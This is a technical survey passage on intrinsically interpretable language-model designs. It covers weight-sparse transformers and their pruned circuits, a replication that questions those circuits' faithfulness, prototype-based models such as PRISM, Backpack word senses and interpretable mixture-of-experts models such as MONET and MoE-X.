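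4. It then changes the number of nodes until the task loss reaches a target, normally 0.15. At that loss the circuit gives the correct token a probability of about 86 per cent.

The researchers tuned the settings of this search separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. Their main measure of a model's interpretability is the average number of edges in the resulting circuits. This measures the circuits' size but doesn't show whether people can understand them, so the researchers also interpreted three by hand. They chose these three because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

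### Closing a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. Given the code `print("hello`, it works in two steps.

The first feed-forward layer reads the token that opens the string. One neuron detects quotation marks and has a positive activation for both kinds. Another distinguishes between them, with a positive activation for a double mark and a negative activation for a single mark.

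An attention head in layer 10 then uses the detector's output to locate the opening quote and copies the classifier's value from there to the end of the text. Suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 5 and each of ten other tokens gets 0 (the numbers are invented). Softmax gives the opening quote e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 10), or about 94 per cent of the attention. If the classifier's value there is +1, for a double quote, the head writes about +0.94, which raises the score of a closing double quote. For a single quote, it would write about −0.94, which raises the score of a closing single quote instead.

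When the researchers fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value, the circuit still did the task almost perfectly. When they removed the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance collapsed. The circuit is therefore sufficient and necessary for the task, at least under this kind of ablation.

The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that its two neurons and two attention channels have in the full network. Some of its nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text, while others also responded to unrelated things. So the circuit diagram explains how the model closes strings in these prompts, but not everything each node does.

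### Counting brackets

A harder task is to decide whether a Python list should end with `]` or, if it is nested inside another list, with `]]`. The circuit marks each opening bracket, and an attention head in layer 2 averages the marks over all the text so far. It stores the result in channel 1249 as an estimate of the nesting depth. A head in layer 4 raises the score of `]]` if this estimate exceeds a threshold.

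Averaging is a poor way to count, because the result depends on the length of the text. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.07:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` (wrong) |

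Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of trick. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the model to close a flat list with `]]`. On long nested lists, even the unpruned model wrongly output `]`, and its errors increased as the activation in channel 1249 fell.

This is the best evidence in the paper that a circuit can describe the whole model, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake on text unlike the prompts they had pruned on. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. That suggests they count in a similar way, but it also means someone might have found the failure without a circuit.

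The explanation is less complete than the one for strings. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges in the full network. The researchers left out some attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two activations by hand to make up for parts they considered redundant. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers say only that they believe the model works this way.

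### Circuit size and model size

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training data. When the researchers made a model sparser without changing its total size, its circuits shrank but its loss rose. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. A wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron needs fewer of them.

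Gao and colleagues found that training on more text reduced the loss but generally made the circuits larger. They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, the layers of the smallest GPT-2 have about 85 million weights.

The largest drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. OpenAI calls the project "a very ambitious bet" in its announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), and says that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

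### Why scattered zeros are slow

In principle, a network with one nonzero weight in 1,000 needs far fewer multiplications. But AI chips get most of their speed from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores and about 60 trillion on its other circuits. In a block of 128 by 256 weights, about 33 would be nonzero, but the chip still fetches and multiplies all 32,768.

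The slower cores can skip zeros, and Gao and colleagues found them more efficient than the tensor cores when less than 1 per cent of the weights were nonzero. This helps when running a finished model, but much less in training. To decide which weights to keep, the program must calculate an update for all of them, including those currently at zero. The optimiser, the part of the program that sets the size of each update, also stores running averages for every weight. Training also starts with all the weights in use, so the network is not very sparse for much of the run.

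Some Nvidia chips have a faster mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This mode can at most double the speed, and the team usually saw smaller gains in its trials. A chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space for the wiring that takes each weight to its multiplier, so the researchers conclude that sparse models can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones. They think better software and training methods could still make sparse models considerably more efficient.

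Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, leogao (2025) says the main aim is a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, which could help researchers build a general theory of how such systems work. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a circuit for a model's high-level goals and principles would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels, and asked how the method would scale to that. The paper acknowledges the problem. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour to produce enormous circuits that only automated tools could interpret, and they say some of it may have no simple description.

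### Bridges to a dense model

Because dense models need so much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connect the two with *bridges*, one before every attention part and every feed-forward part. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts it back.

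Training has three aims besides predicting the next token. The encoder and decoder must convert hidden states accurately. Computations that start in the dense model and finish in the sparse one, and those that go the other way, must give nearly the same probabilities as the dense model alone. The last two aims matter because the two models could have similar hidden states and still compute the next step differently.

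Ideally, the two models would be interchangeable at every step. A four-layer model has eight steps, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose one model or the other at each step. To save compute, the researchers trained only on mixtures that switch models once.

In one test, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model code with a double-quoted string. They found the channel in the sparse model that held the type of quote, set it to its value for a single quote, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. In the other test, they changed a channel that marks lines that should end in a colon, such as `while True`. The effect was in the expected direction but weaker.

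These two tests show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to something that affects the dense model's output, but not that the sparse model explains the dense one as a whole. The researchers call the tests preliminary. Training a bridge for a frontier model on all kinds of text would be very expensive, so they suggest limiting it to a narrow but important subject such as deception or refusal.

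### The February 2026 replication

In February 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained weight-sparse models on short English stories and repeated the main experiments. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they were not accurate descriptions of how the models worked.

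One test applied pruning to a nonsensical task. In the sensible version, the model read a phrase like "when Rita went home," and predicted "she" or "he". In the nonsensical version, the correct answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The full model had no reason to behave this way, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible task needed about 10 nodes. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few.

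Pruning can also change what the parts do. In the full model, one attention head attended back to the person's name. In the pruned circuit for the same task, it attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive except at names. Other nodes changed meaning once the rest of the network was removed.

The most serious problem arose with new prompts. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", whichever matches the first person named. Every prompt used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could get the right answer by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different answers when both people are men or both are women.

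The full model was right on 81 per cent of those same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. The researcher ran the pruning program 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the shortcut and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they would have been poor predictors of the full model's behaviour on those prompts.

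One reason may be that pruning can exploit LayerNorm. Suppose 50 nodes each push slightly towards the right answer, and pruning keeps 5 of them. Their combined push is only a tenth as strong, but the hidden state is also smaller, so the final LayerNorm scales it up and the 5 nodes seem to be enough. When the researcher held the scaling at its value in the full model, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. The circuits then generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this change doesn't fully solve the problem.

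These experiments don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits, because the replication set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Setting them to zero usually gave much smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, but using them gave circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

In OpenAI's second test, removing a circuit from the full model should ruin the model's performance. The nonsense circuit would fail this test too, because the full model can't do the nonsense task to begin with. A circuit that had learned the pronoun shortcut might still pass if it shared enough nodes with the mechanism the model uses.

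The researcher blames the pruning method and says the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. Instead of judging progress only by circuit size and task loss, the researcher recommends choosing a good measure of faithfulness, redesigning pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

One candidate for that measure is *causal scrubbing*, which Gao and colleagues also discuss. It requires that the result stay the same when any node outside the circuit takes any value it had on other text, and when nodes inside the circuit swap values that supposedly mean the same thing. OpenAI's circuits don't fully pass, and the team found even the requirement for outside nodes much harder to meet than mean ablation.

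Another proposal is to remove many subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an opponent trying to break the circuit. When pruning removes all the outside nodes at once, it can produce a circuit for which their effects happen to cancel. Such a circuit is much harder to find if the result has to hold for every subset.

### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study when a single weight matters across the model's ordinary text, without pruning. They set the weight to zero, find the places where the predictions change most, and show these to the language model Gemini 3 Flash. It writes up to 100 short rules in Python, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

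To test a rule, they first remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and then remove it only where the rule applies. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.00040. If keeping it only where the rule applies raises the loss by 0.00004, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If keeping it only in the other places raises the loss by 0.00036, those places account for 10 per cent. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

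They tested OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from the February replication, and the ordinary small language model Pythia-70m. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights sampled from the feed-forward layers that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Replication, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
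| Replication, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The relative advantage of the sparse models grows as the test gets stricter. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent as the share of weights that are interpretable, which matches none of the columns for the sparse models. A conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. Those are the results for one new sample. The last column is the safest to quote.

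By that measure, 85 per cent or more of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say the great majority of parameters in these models can be explained, but they are counting the zeros, which make up 98 or 99 per cent of the weights and need no explanation. More usefully, they found that about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed the strict test.

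The method may miss some weights that have a simple role. Most of the rules are based on a single word or its immediate neighbours, so they can't describe, for example, a weight that matters only inside an unfinished string. A rule also describes when a weight matters, but not what it does. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

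Single weights can reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model appeared to detect numbers, and several of its nine nonzero input weights handled different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits.

### Sparsity at a lower price

Scaling remains the main obstacle. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge and training as much more compute-intensive than usual. Some researchers have therefore looked for kinds of sparsity that require less compute.

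*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) returns to Anthropic's idea of restricting the neurons, but with a firm limit. Only the 8 most active of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer can affect a given token. The others have values of exactly zero, and no LayerNorm directly follows to restore them.

A language model wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict which texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense model's loss. Korznikov and colleagues argue that extra width need not add much compute when so few neurons are active, but they tested this only in five-layer models trained on children's stories.

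They also found small circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95 per cent of the probability the model gave to "eat". But they found this circuit by searching for a small set of neurons that still worked with all the others set to zero, so the doubts raised by the February replication apply here too.

Other methods start from a finished dense model. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a trained model's attention sparse. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on the weights, replacing each matrix W with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

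W ≈ A · B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Researchers can switch these units off one at a time, much as they do with the nodes in OpenAI's models.

The team replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the smallest GPT-2 and briefly retrained the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with the same number of nonzero weights that the team trained from scratch by OpenAI's method. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 2.9 billion needed to train the model from scratch. This comparison leaves out the original training of GPT-2, which is fair when the dense model already exists.

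On two of four tasks, the converted model's circuits were about as small as those of the model trained from scratch. On the other two, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch barely affected its performance, or even improved it, while removing the converted model's circuits hurt performance. This is a weak test of OpenAI's approach, though, because about a third of the weights in both models were nonzero, compared with as few as 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's.

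Yan and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices. Replacing many is harder because the errors add up from layer to layer. In GPT-2, the retraining lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44.

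## Language models made of prototypes, word senses or small experts

In OpenAI's sparse models, people still have to find the meaningful parts by pruning. Other researchers build language models from parts that are separate from the start: prototypes that stand for typical pieces of training text, several "senses" for each word, or many small expert networks. People can see which parts contributed to a result and remove one to test what it did. How much this explains depends on where the parts are in the network and whether each has a single meaning.

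### PRISM's prototypes

This family began with ProtoPNet, the part-matching image classifier that Rudin helped develop and recommends for identifying birds. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to text in a design called PRISM. They work at Harvard University and Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling.

A direct copy of ProtoPNet would be far too large, because every prototype would need its own score for every token in the vocabulary. With 16,384 prototypes and 50,257 tokens, that makes 823 million scores, more than half as many weights as PRISM's largest model has in total. PRISM instead makes each prototype a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, so that the model's ordinary scoring step can handle it. This takes 26 million weights. To predict a token, PRISM works as follows:

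1. An ordinary transformer produces a hidden state.
2. The program measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and each prototype, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. It sets negative similarities to zero and keeps only the *k* largest, for example 16.
4. It multiplies each remaining prototype by its similarity and adds up the results. Whatever part of the hidden state is left over is the residual, *r*.

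The logits then split into one contribution per prototype:

ℓ = W · r + Σ a_i (W · p_i)

Here W holds the scoring weights, p_i is a prototype and a_i is its similarity. Because a_i is never negative, a prototype always favours the same tokens, with a strength that depends on a_i.

The researchers show how a small PRISM model trained on children's stories predicts the next word after "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". One prototype, which responds to idioms, supplies most of the score for "bit". Another raises the scores of "help", "work" and "fix", and a third raises those of "love", "care" and "effort". A fourth, related to social support, raises the scores of "help" and "patience". Twelve more prototypes and the residual also contribute. The reader can look up training passages that strongly activate each prototype.

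Nobody labels PRISM's prototypes in advance. Two extra losses tie them to the training text. One pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch, and the other pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. ProtoPNet also replaces each prototype with a real training example. PRISM instead keeps each prototype at the centre of a group of similar contexts, because a context usually allows several next words and a single example shows only one. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, names the prototypes after training, so the names are post-hoc, although the prototypes themselves are part of the model.

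Training losses that pull the prototypes towards real text make them much more specific. For the word "cake" in "she made a big, yummy cake", the main prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" in a model trained without these losses, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" in a model trained with them. Adding the losses raised the validation loss only slightly, from 1.244 to 1.251.

As in Steerling, the parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the equation alone doesn't show that the model depends on its prototypes. Ley and colleagues provide better evidence by adding prototypes to a finished dense model and training them. The best match between those prototypes and real hidden states averaged at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 when they trained the whole network with prototypes from the start. So the design changes what the transformer learns. PRISM also uses the same vector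 to detect and represent a prototype, which avoids the mismatch that made some of Steerling's concepts hard to activate.

The residual still matters. Removing it from the small model raised the loss by 0.64, so the model gave the correct token about half as much probability on average. Removing the prototypes instead raised the loss by 8.1 and left the model close to guessing. With 64 active prototypes rather than 16, removing the residual raised the loss by only 0.20, but each prediction was spread over vaguer prototypes.

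### What PRISM costs

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion weights on up to 50 billion tokens. The table compares them with ordinary models after 10 billion tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the validation loss, so lower is better, and a model that guessed evenly among 20 tokens would score 20. The benchmark figure averages scores on seven multiple-choice tests.

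| Training text | Weights | Perplexity: ordinary | Perplexity: PRISM | Benchmarks: ordinary | Benchmarks: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124M | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350M | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760M | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6B | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89% | 48.95% |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6B | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67% | 47.32% |

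The benchmark gap is never more than 2.5 points, but these tests don't distinguish well between models this small. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, and every model scored between 50 and 54 per cent. The difference is clearer in perplexity, which was 15 per cent higher for PRISM on Nemotron-CC. PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match what the ordinary model had achieved with 10 billion. The good result for the largest FineWeb-Edu model came from a later run with better settings, so it doesn't show that the gap closes with size.

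The paper's abstract refers to "matched dense baselines" for models trained on up to 50 billion tokens, but the researchers trained the baselines, which are ordinary models, on only 10 billion. Nobody knows how far ahead an ordinary model would be after 50 billion. PRISM adds little computation per step, and the largest PRISM model trains at 97 per cent of the speed of its ordinary counterpart.

### Tracing a prediction to training text

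PRISM's main selling point is *training data attribution*, which means finding the training examples that made an output likely. The usual method scores a training example *s* against a query *q* like this:

S(s → q) = ⟨∇L_q, H⁻¹ ∇L_s⟩

∇L_s describes how learning from the example would change the weights, ∇L_q describes how changing the weights would affect the output in question, and H describes how the effects of different weights interact. The example gets a high score if the two gradients align after H is used to correct for these interactions. For a whole language model, H is far too large to compute exactly.

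Ley and colleagues restrict the calculation to the prototypes. Each position in the training text activates only *k* of them, so the program can record in advance which ones were active and how strongly. It then uses these short records to answer queries without running the model on the training text again. The clustering losses also help by making different groups of prototypes respond to different text. This leaves fewer interactions for H to account for, and simple approximations of it introduce less error.

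In tests on the children's stories, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, an established approximation for the full network. Without the stored records, it was only twice as fast. The fastest version kept about 80 per cent of the stories that the full prototype calculation placed in its top 5 per cent, and its rankings overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC.

Speed and agreement with another approximation are useful, but the researchers didn't remove the top-ranked stories and retrain the model to see whether the output changed. They call this an important next step. The score also treats the transformer as fixed, even though the same stories helped train it and it determines which prototypes become active. The score would therefore give a publisher a good list of candidates, but it wouldn't prove that the publisher's articles caused a particular output.

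### Editing PRISM

Two experiments tested whether people can control PRISM through its prototypes. In one, the researchers froze the 1.6-billion-weight model and trained a small controller to turn active prototypes up or down. The model had chosen "white light" when asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED. The controller weakened a prototype for colours and strengthened two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat". Across four tests, the controller raised average accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with 0.3 for a similar controller attached to a sparse autoencoder. The average leaves out tests with two possible answers, on which neither controller helped consistently.

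In the other experiment, the researchers used a keyword filter to find 86 prototypes that favoured sexual words, then suppressed them while the model wrote 50,000 passages. A language model rated the sexual content from 0 to 2, and the average rating fell from 0.67 to 0.15 with almost no change in the quality of the writing. But the program subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, so it pushed the model away from those words instead of only removing the prototypes' effect. Ley and colleagues describe this as removing the impact of part of the training data. The result is better evidence that the prototypes control vocabulary, because the researchers chose them by the words they favour and did not change the transformer that learned from the data.

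PRISM therefore makes the last step of the computation interpretable but leaves the transformer as opaque as Steerling's. Ley and colleagues propose placing prototypes inside the transformer's layers, which would let people investigate what activated an output prototype.

### The Prototype Transformer

In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) already put prototypes in every layer, but they use the word differently. Their prototypes replace attention, and no loss ties them to training examples.

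Each layer has 32 prototypes, each with its own channel. A *write gate* compares every earlier token with the prototypes and divides that token's information among the channels accordingly. Each channel keeps a running average of what it receives. A *read gate* then compares the current token with the prototypes to decide how much to take from each channel. At every token, the weight of older information is multiplied by a factor β, which each channel learns separately. With β at 0.9, information loses half its weight in about 6.6 tokens. Channels with short memories tend to handle punctuation and common words.

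The design encourages each channel to specialise, because a channel that averaged unrelated things would blur them together. One prototype in layer 9 responds to female words. When the researchers disrupted it, the probability of "women" in test sentences fell by 3.1 per cent on average and by up to 16.6 per cent. The model's overall perplexity hardly changed. Disrupting a prototype for male words raised the probability of "women".

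The prototypes are far from fully specialised. GPT-5.1 examined the text that most activated each one and found an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype, compared with 4.3 per feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on an ordinary model and 5.0 per attention head in that model. The prototypes are therefore slightly easier to label than what post-hoc methods recover, but Yordanov and colleagues say that the labels are approximations.

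The largest Prototype Transformer had 12 layers and a perplexity of 29.5 (lower is better), compared with 25.8 for an ordinary transformer of the same depth and width. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 67.6 against 71.6. A language model that compared samples of their writing rated the Prototype Transformer's higher. The Prototype Transformer's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas that of ordinary attention grows with the square of the length, but its narrow channels do not easily carry everything that a long text requires. Lengthening the context of a small version from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised its perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while the three rival designs improved slightly.

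In this model, people can see which channels carry information between positions, but they can't interpret the information itself, which is still a list of unlabelled numbers. They also can't interpret the ordinary feed-forward layers that process it.

### Backpack models and word senses

In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) give each word in the vocabulary 16 *sense vectors*, which are the same wherever the word appears. A Backpack model makes its final prediction by adding up the sense vectors of the words in the text. The vectors don't correspond to dictionary senses. For "science", one makes "fiction" and "denial" more likely as later words, another does the same for "replication", and another for "religion" and "religions".

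A transformer reads the text and decides how much weight each sense gets:

o_i = Σ_j Σ_l α_lij C(x_j)_l

C(x_j)_l is sense *l* of the word at position *j*, and α_lij is its nonnegative weight in the prediction at position *i*. The model multiplies the sum o_i by its scoring weights to get the logits. Because both steps are linear, multiplying a single sense by the same scoring weights shows what it would add to each word's logit in any prediction, up to the factor α.

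This makes it possible to edit a word everywhere at once. The researchers noticed that sense 10 of many professions carried a gender stereotype. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sense 10 of "nurse" at full weight adds 3 to the logit of "she" and subtracts 1 from that of "he". If the transformer gives the sense a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to "she" and subtracts 0.5 from "he". Deleting it narrows the gap between the two logits by 2, which divides the ratio of the probability of "she" to that of "he" by *e*², or about 7.4. The sense vectors aren't inputs to the transformer, so the edit doesn't change any of the weights α.

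Hewitt and colleagues used prompts such as "My CEO said that" and divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by the probability of the other. An unbiased model would score 1. Their Backpack scored 4.34, which fell to 2.88 when they deleted sense 10 of the profession word and to 2.16 when they tuned the amount of deletion for each profession. An ordinary transformer scored 7.02, and removing the direction between "he" and "she" from its word embeddings lowered this only to 6.72. The test is narrow because each prompt contained only one profession, but it shows that a predictable edit to the Backpack reduced bias much more than a comparable edit to an ordinary model.

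The largest Backpack has 170 million weights, of which 124 million belong to the transformer that chooses the senses. Its perplexity is 20.1, about the same as the 20.2 of an ordinary transformer with 124 million weights. The readable part adds about 37 per cent to the model's size but improves performance little. The Backpack did better at predicting the last word of long passages but worse on a test of English grammar (76.3 per cent against 81.9). Hewitt and colleagues didn't test larger models and say they are uncertain whether the design would remain competitive.

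A common objection to Backpacks is that adding up word senses cannot handle negation. *Backpack Language Models* replies that the transformer can recognise a "not" and shift the weights to suitable senses. That may well be true, but then the difficult step happens inside the transformer, which nobody can read. A reader learns that sense 10 of "nurse" had a weight of 0.5 and what it contributed, but not why the transformer assigned that weight. A text of 512 tokens also has 8,192 senses to add up. The paper says that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, "but we believe no architecture is."

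### Why modular does not mean readable

A *mixture-of-experts* model divides the feed-forward part of a layer into separate networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The result is a weighted sum of those experts' outputs. Developers use this design mainly because it lets a model have many more weights without using them all on every token. Gao and colleagues' survey also treats it as the main example of interpretability through modules, since anyone can see which experts handled a word.

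However, the router learns to send tokens wherever that reduces the loss, and most designs add a penalty that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. Neither the loss nor the penalty requires an expert to specialize in one subject. If a layer has eight experts and the training text covers thousands of subjects, each expert has to handle many of them. Each expert is also a dense network, so its neurons can mix unrelated features as they do in an ordinary model.

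Using more experts makes each one more specialized, but some still mix unrelated subjects. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) removed experts from image classifiers one at a time and checked which kinds of image the model then got wrong. As the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, the errors caused by each removal became concentrated in fewer kinds of image. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) labels all 128 experts in one layer of a language model. Some labels name one subject, such as "Java and Android programming", but another reads "programming string manipulation and recipes".

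There is also evidence that ordinary mixture-of-experts models are easier to interpret than dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained probes to detect concepts from a model's neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe that used one neuron often did almost as well as one that used many, while in dense models a single neuron was often not enough. These results don't rule out that the same neuron also carries other information.

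### MONET's 262,144 experts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, give each layer 262,144 experts, in the hope that each will be small enough to have one meaning. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so MONET builds them from halves. In the simpler of its two versions, a layer has 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves, and any lower half can combine with any upper half:

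E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

U_i and b_i belong to the lower half, V_j and c_j belong to the upper half, and σ is the activation function. The layer stores only 1,024 halves, which form 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. The other version splits each expert into left and right halves.

This saving makes the experts less independent. Expert (32, 49) shares its lower half with 511 other experts and its upper half with another 511. Retraining or deleting its weights therefore affects all 1,022 of them, although the program can still block that particular combination.

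To find out what an expert does, Park and colleagues looked at the tokens that the router sent to it most strongly. They labelled expert 147,040 in one model "Chemical Compounds". Its top examples include HClO, SO2 and CCl4, but also "Formula F1 and Formula F2", from a passage about a product's benefits, and "the formulas, R3 and R4". The expert may respond to letters in short codes, whether or not they relate to chemistry. A list of top examples also leaves out everything that activates the unit less strongly, as it did with Anthropic's SoLU models.

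The better version of the model was trained on 100 billion tokens at three sizes, up to 4.1 billion weights. Across eight tests, it averaged 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points below ordinary models of similar size without examples in the prompt, and 0.7 to 1.7 points below with five worked examples. The simpler version scored about two points below ordinary models without examples. Park and colleagues also report that they could control knowledge of particular subjects, languages and toxic writing through the experts without harming general performance.

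### MoE-X and the chess test

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, take the opposite approach with MoE-X, which has only eight experts per layer but makes the neurons inside them sparse. They first trained small models to predict chess games written in standard notation. Chess is convenient because the board position provides a known list of facts that a good player must track. Neurons matched those facts better in models with more neurons per layer and fewer of them active at once.

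A mixture of experts is already wide, because all its experts together amount to one large layer. To keep few neurons active, MoE-X sets negative values to zero with a ReLU. This reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The router then picks the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. It estimates this from the average μ and spread σ of the values that an expert's neurons would take, assuming that they follow a bell curve:

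share of neurons active ≈ Φ(μ / σ)

Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a given point. If μ/σ is −1 for one expert and −2 for another, about 16 per cent of the first expert's neurons would be active and about 2 per cent of the second's. If each expert has 2,048 neurons, that is roughly 325 active neurons in the first and 47 in the second, so the router favours the second, which has fewer. Training can also use this formula to reduce the number of active neurons in an expert.

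Yang and colleagues scored the models in two ways. *Coverage* is the accuracy of the best neuron for detecting each fact about the board, averaged over the facts. *Reconstruction* measures how well the position can be recovered from the neurons together. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
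| MONET, simpler version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary mixture does nearly as well as MoE-X on coverage, so most of that gain comes from using experts. Part of the gain may be due to size. The models use the same number of weights per token, but eight experts provide four times as many neurons as the dense model, and a search for the best neuron is more likely to succeed when there are more of them. The improvement in reconstruction comes almost entirely from ReLU, which raised the score to 0.829 before the researchers changed the router.

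On a chess test, MONET and SoLU, both designed to be interpretable, scored below the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that MONET scored low because its experts share parts. One test on chess can't refute results from language, but it is a good reason to distrust tests that developers choose for their own models, including this one.

For language, a model with 70 billion weights wrote a description of each neuron and then predicted which texts would activate it. Neurons in the smaller MoE-X were about as predictable as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and those in the larger one were more predictable. MoE-X also had lower perplexity than GPT-2, but it used more weights per token and far more in total. In a fairer comparison, with an ordinary mixture of experts of the same size, MoE-X was worse in five of eight cases and better in three, mostly by small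 margins. The cases covered two model sizes and four collections of text. MoE-X's neurons are therefore easier to label with little loss in performance, but its attention layers are unchanged, and neither MoE-X nor MONET shows how the experts in one layer affect the choice of experts in the next.

### Gradient routing

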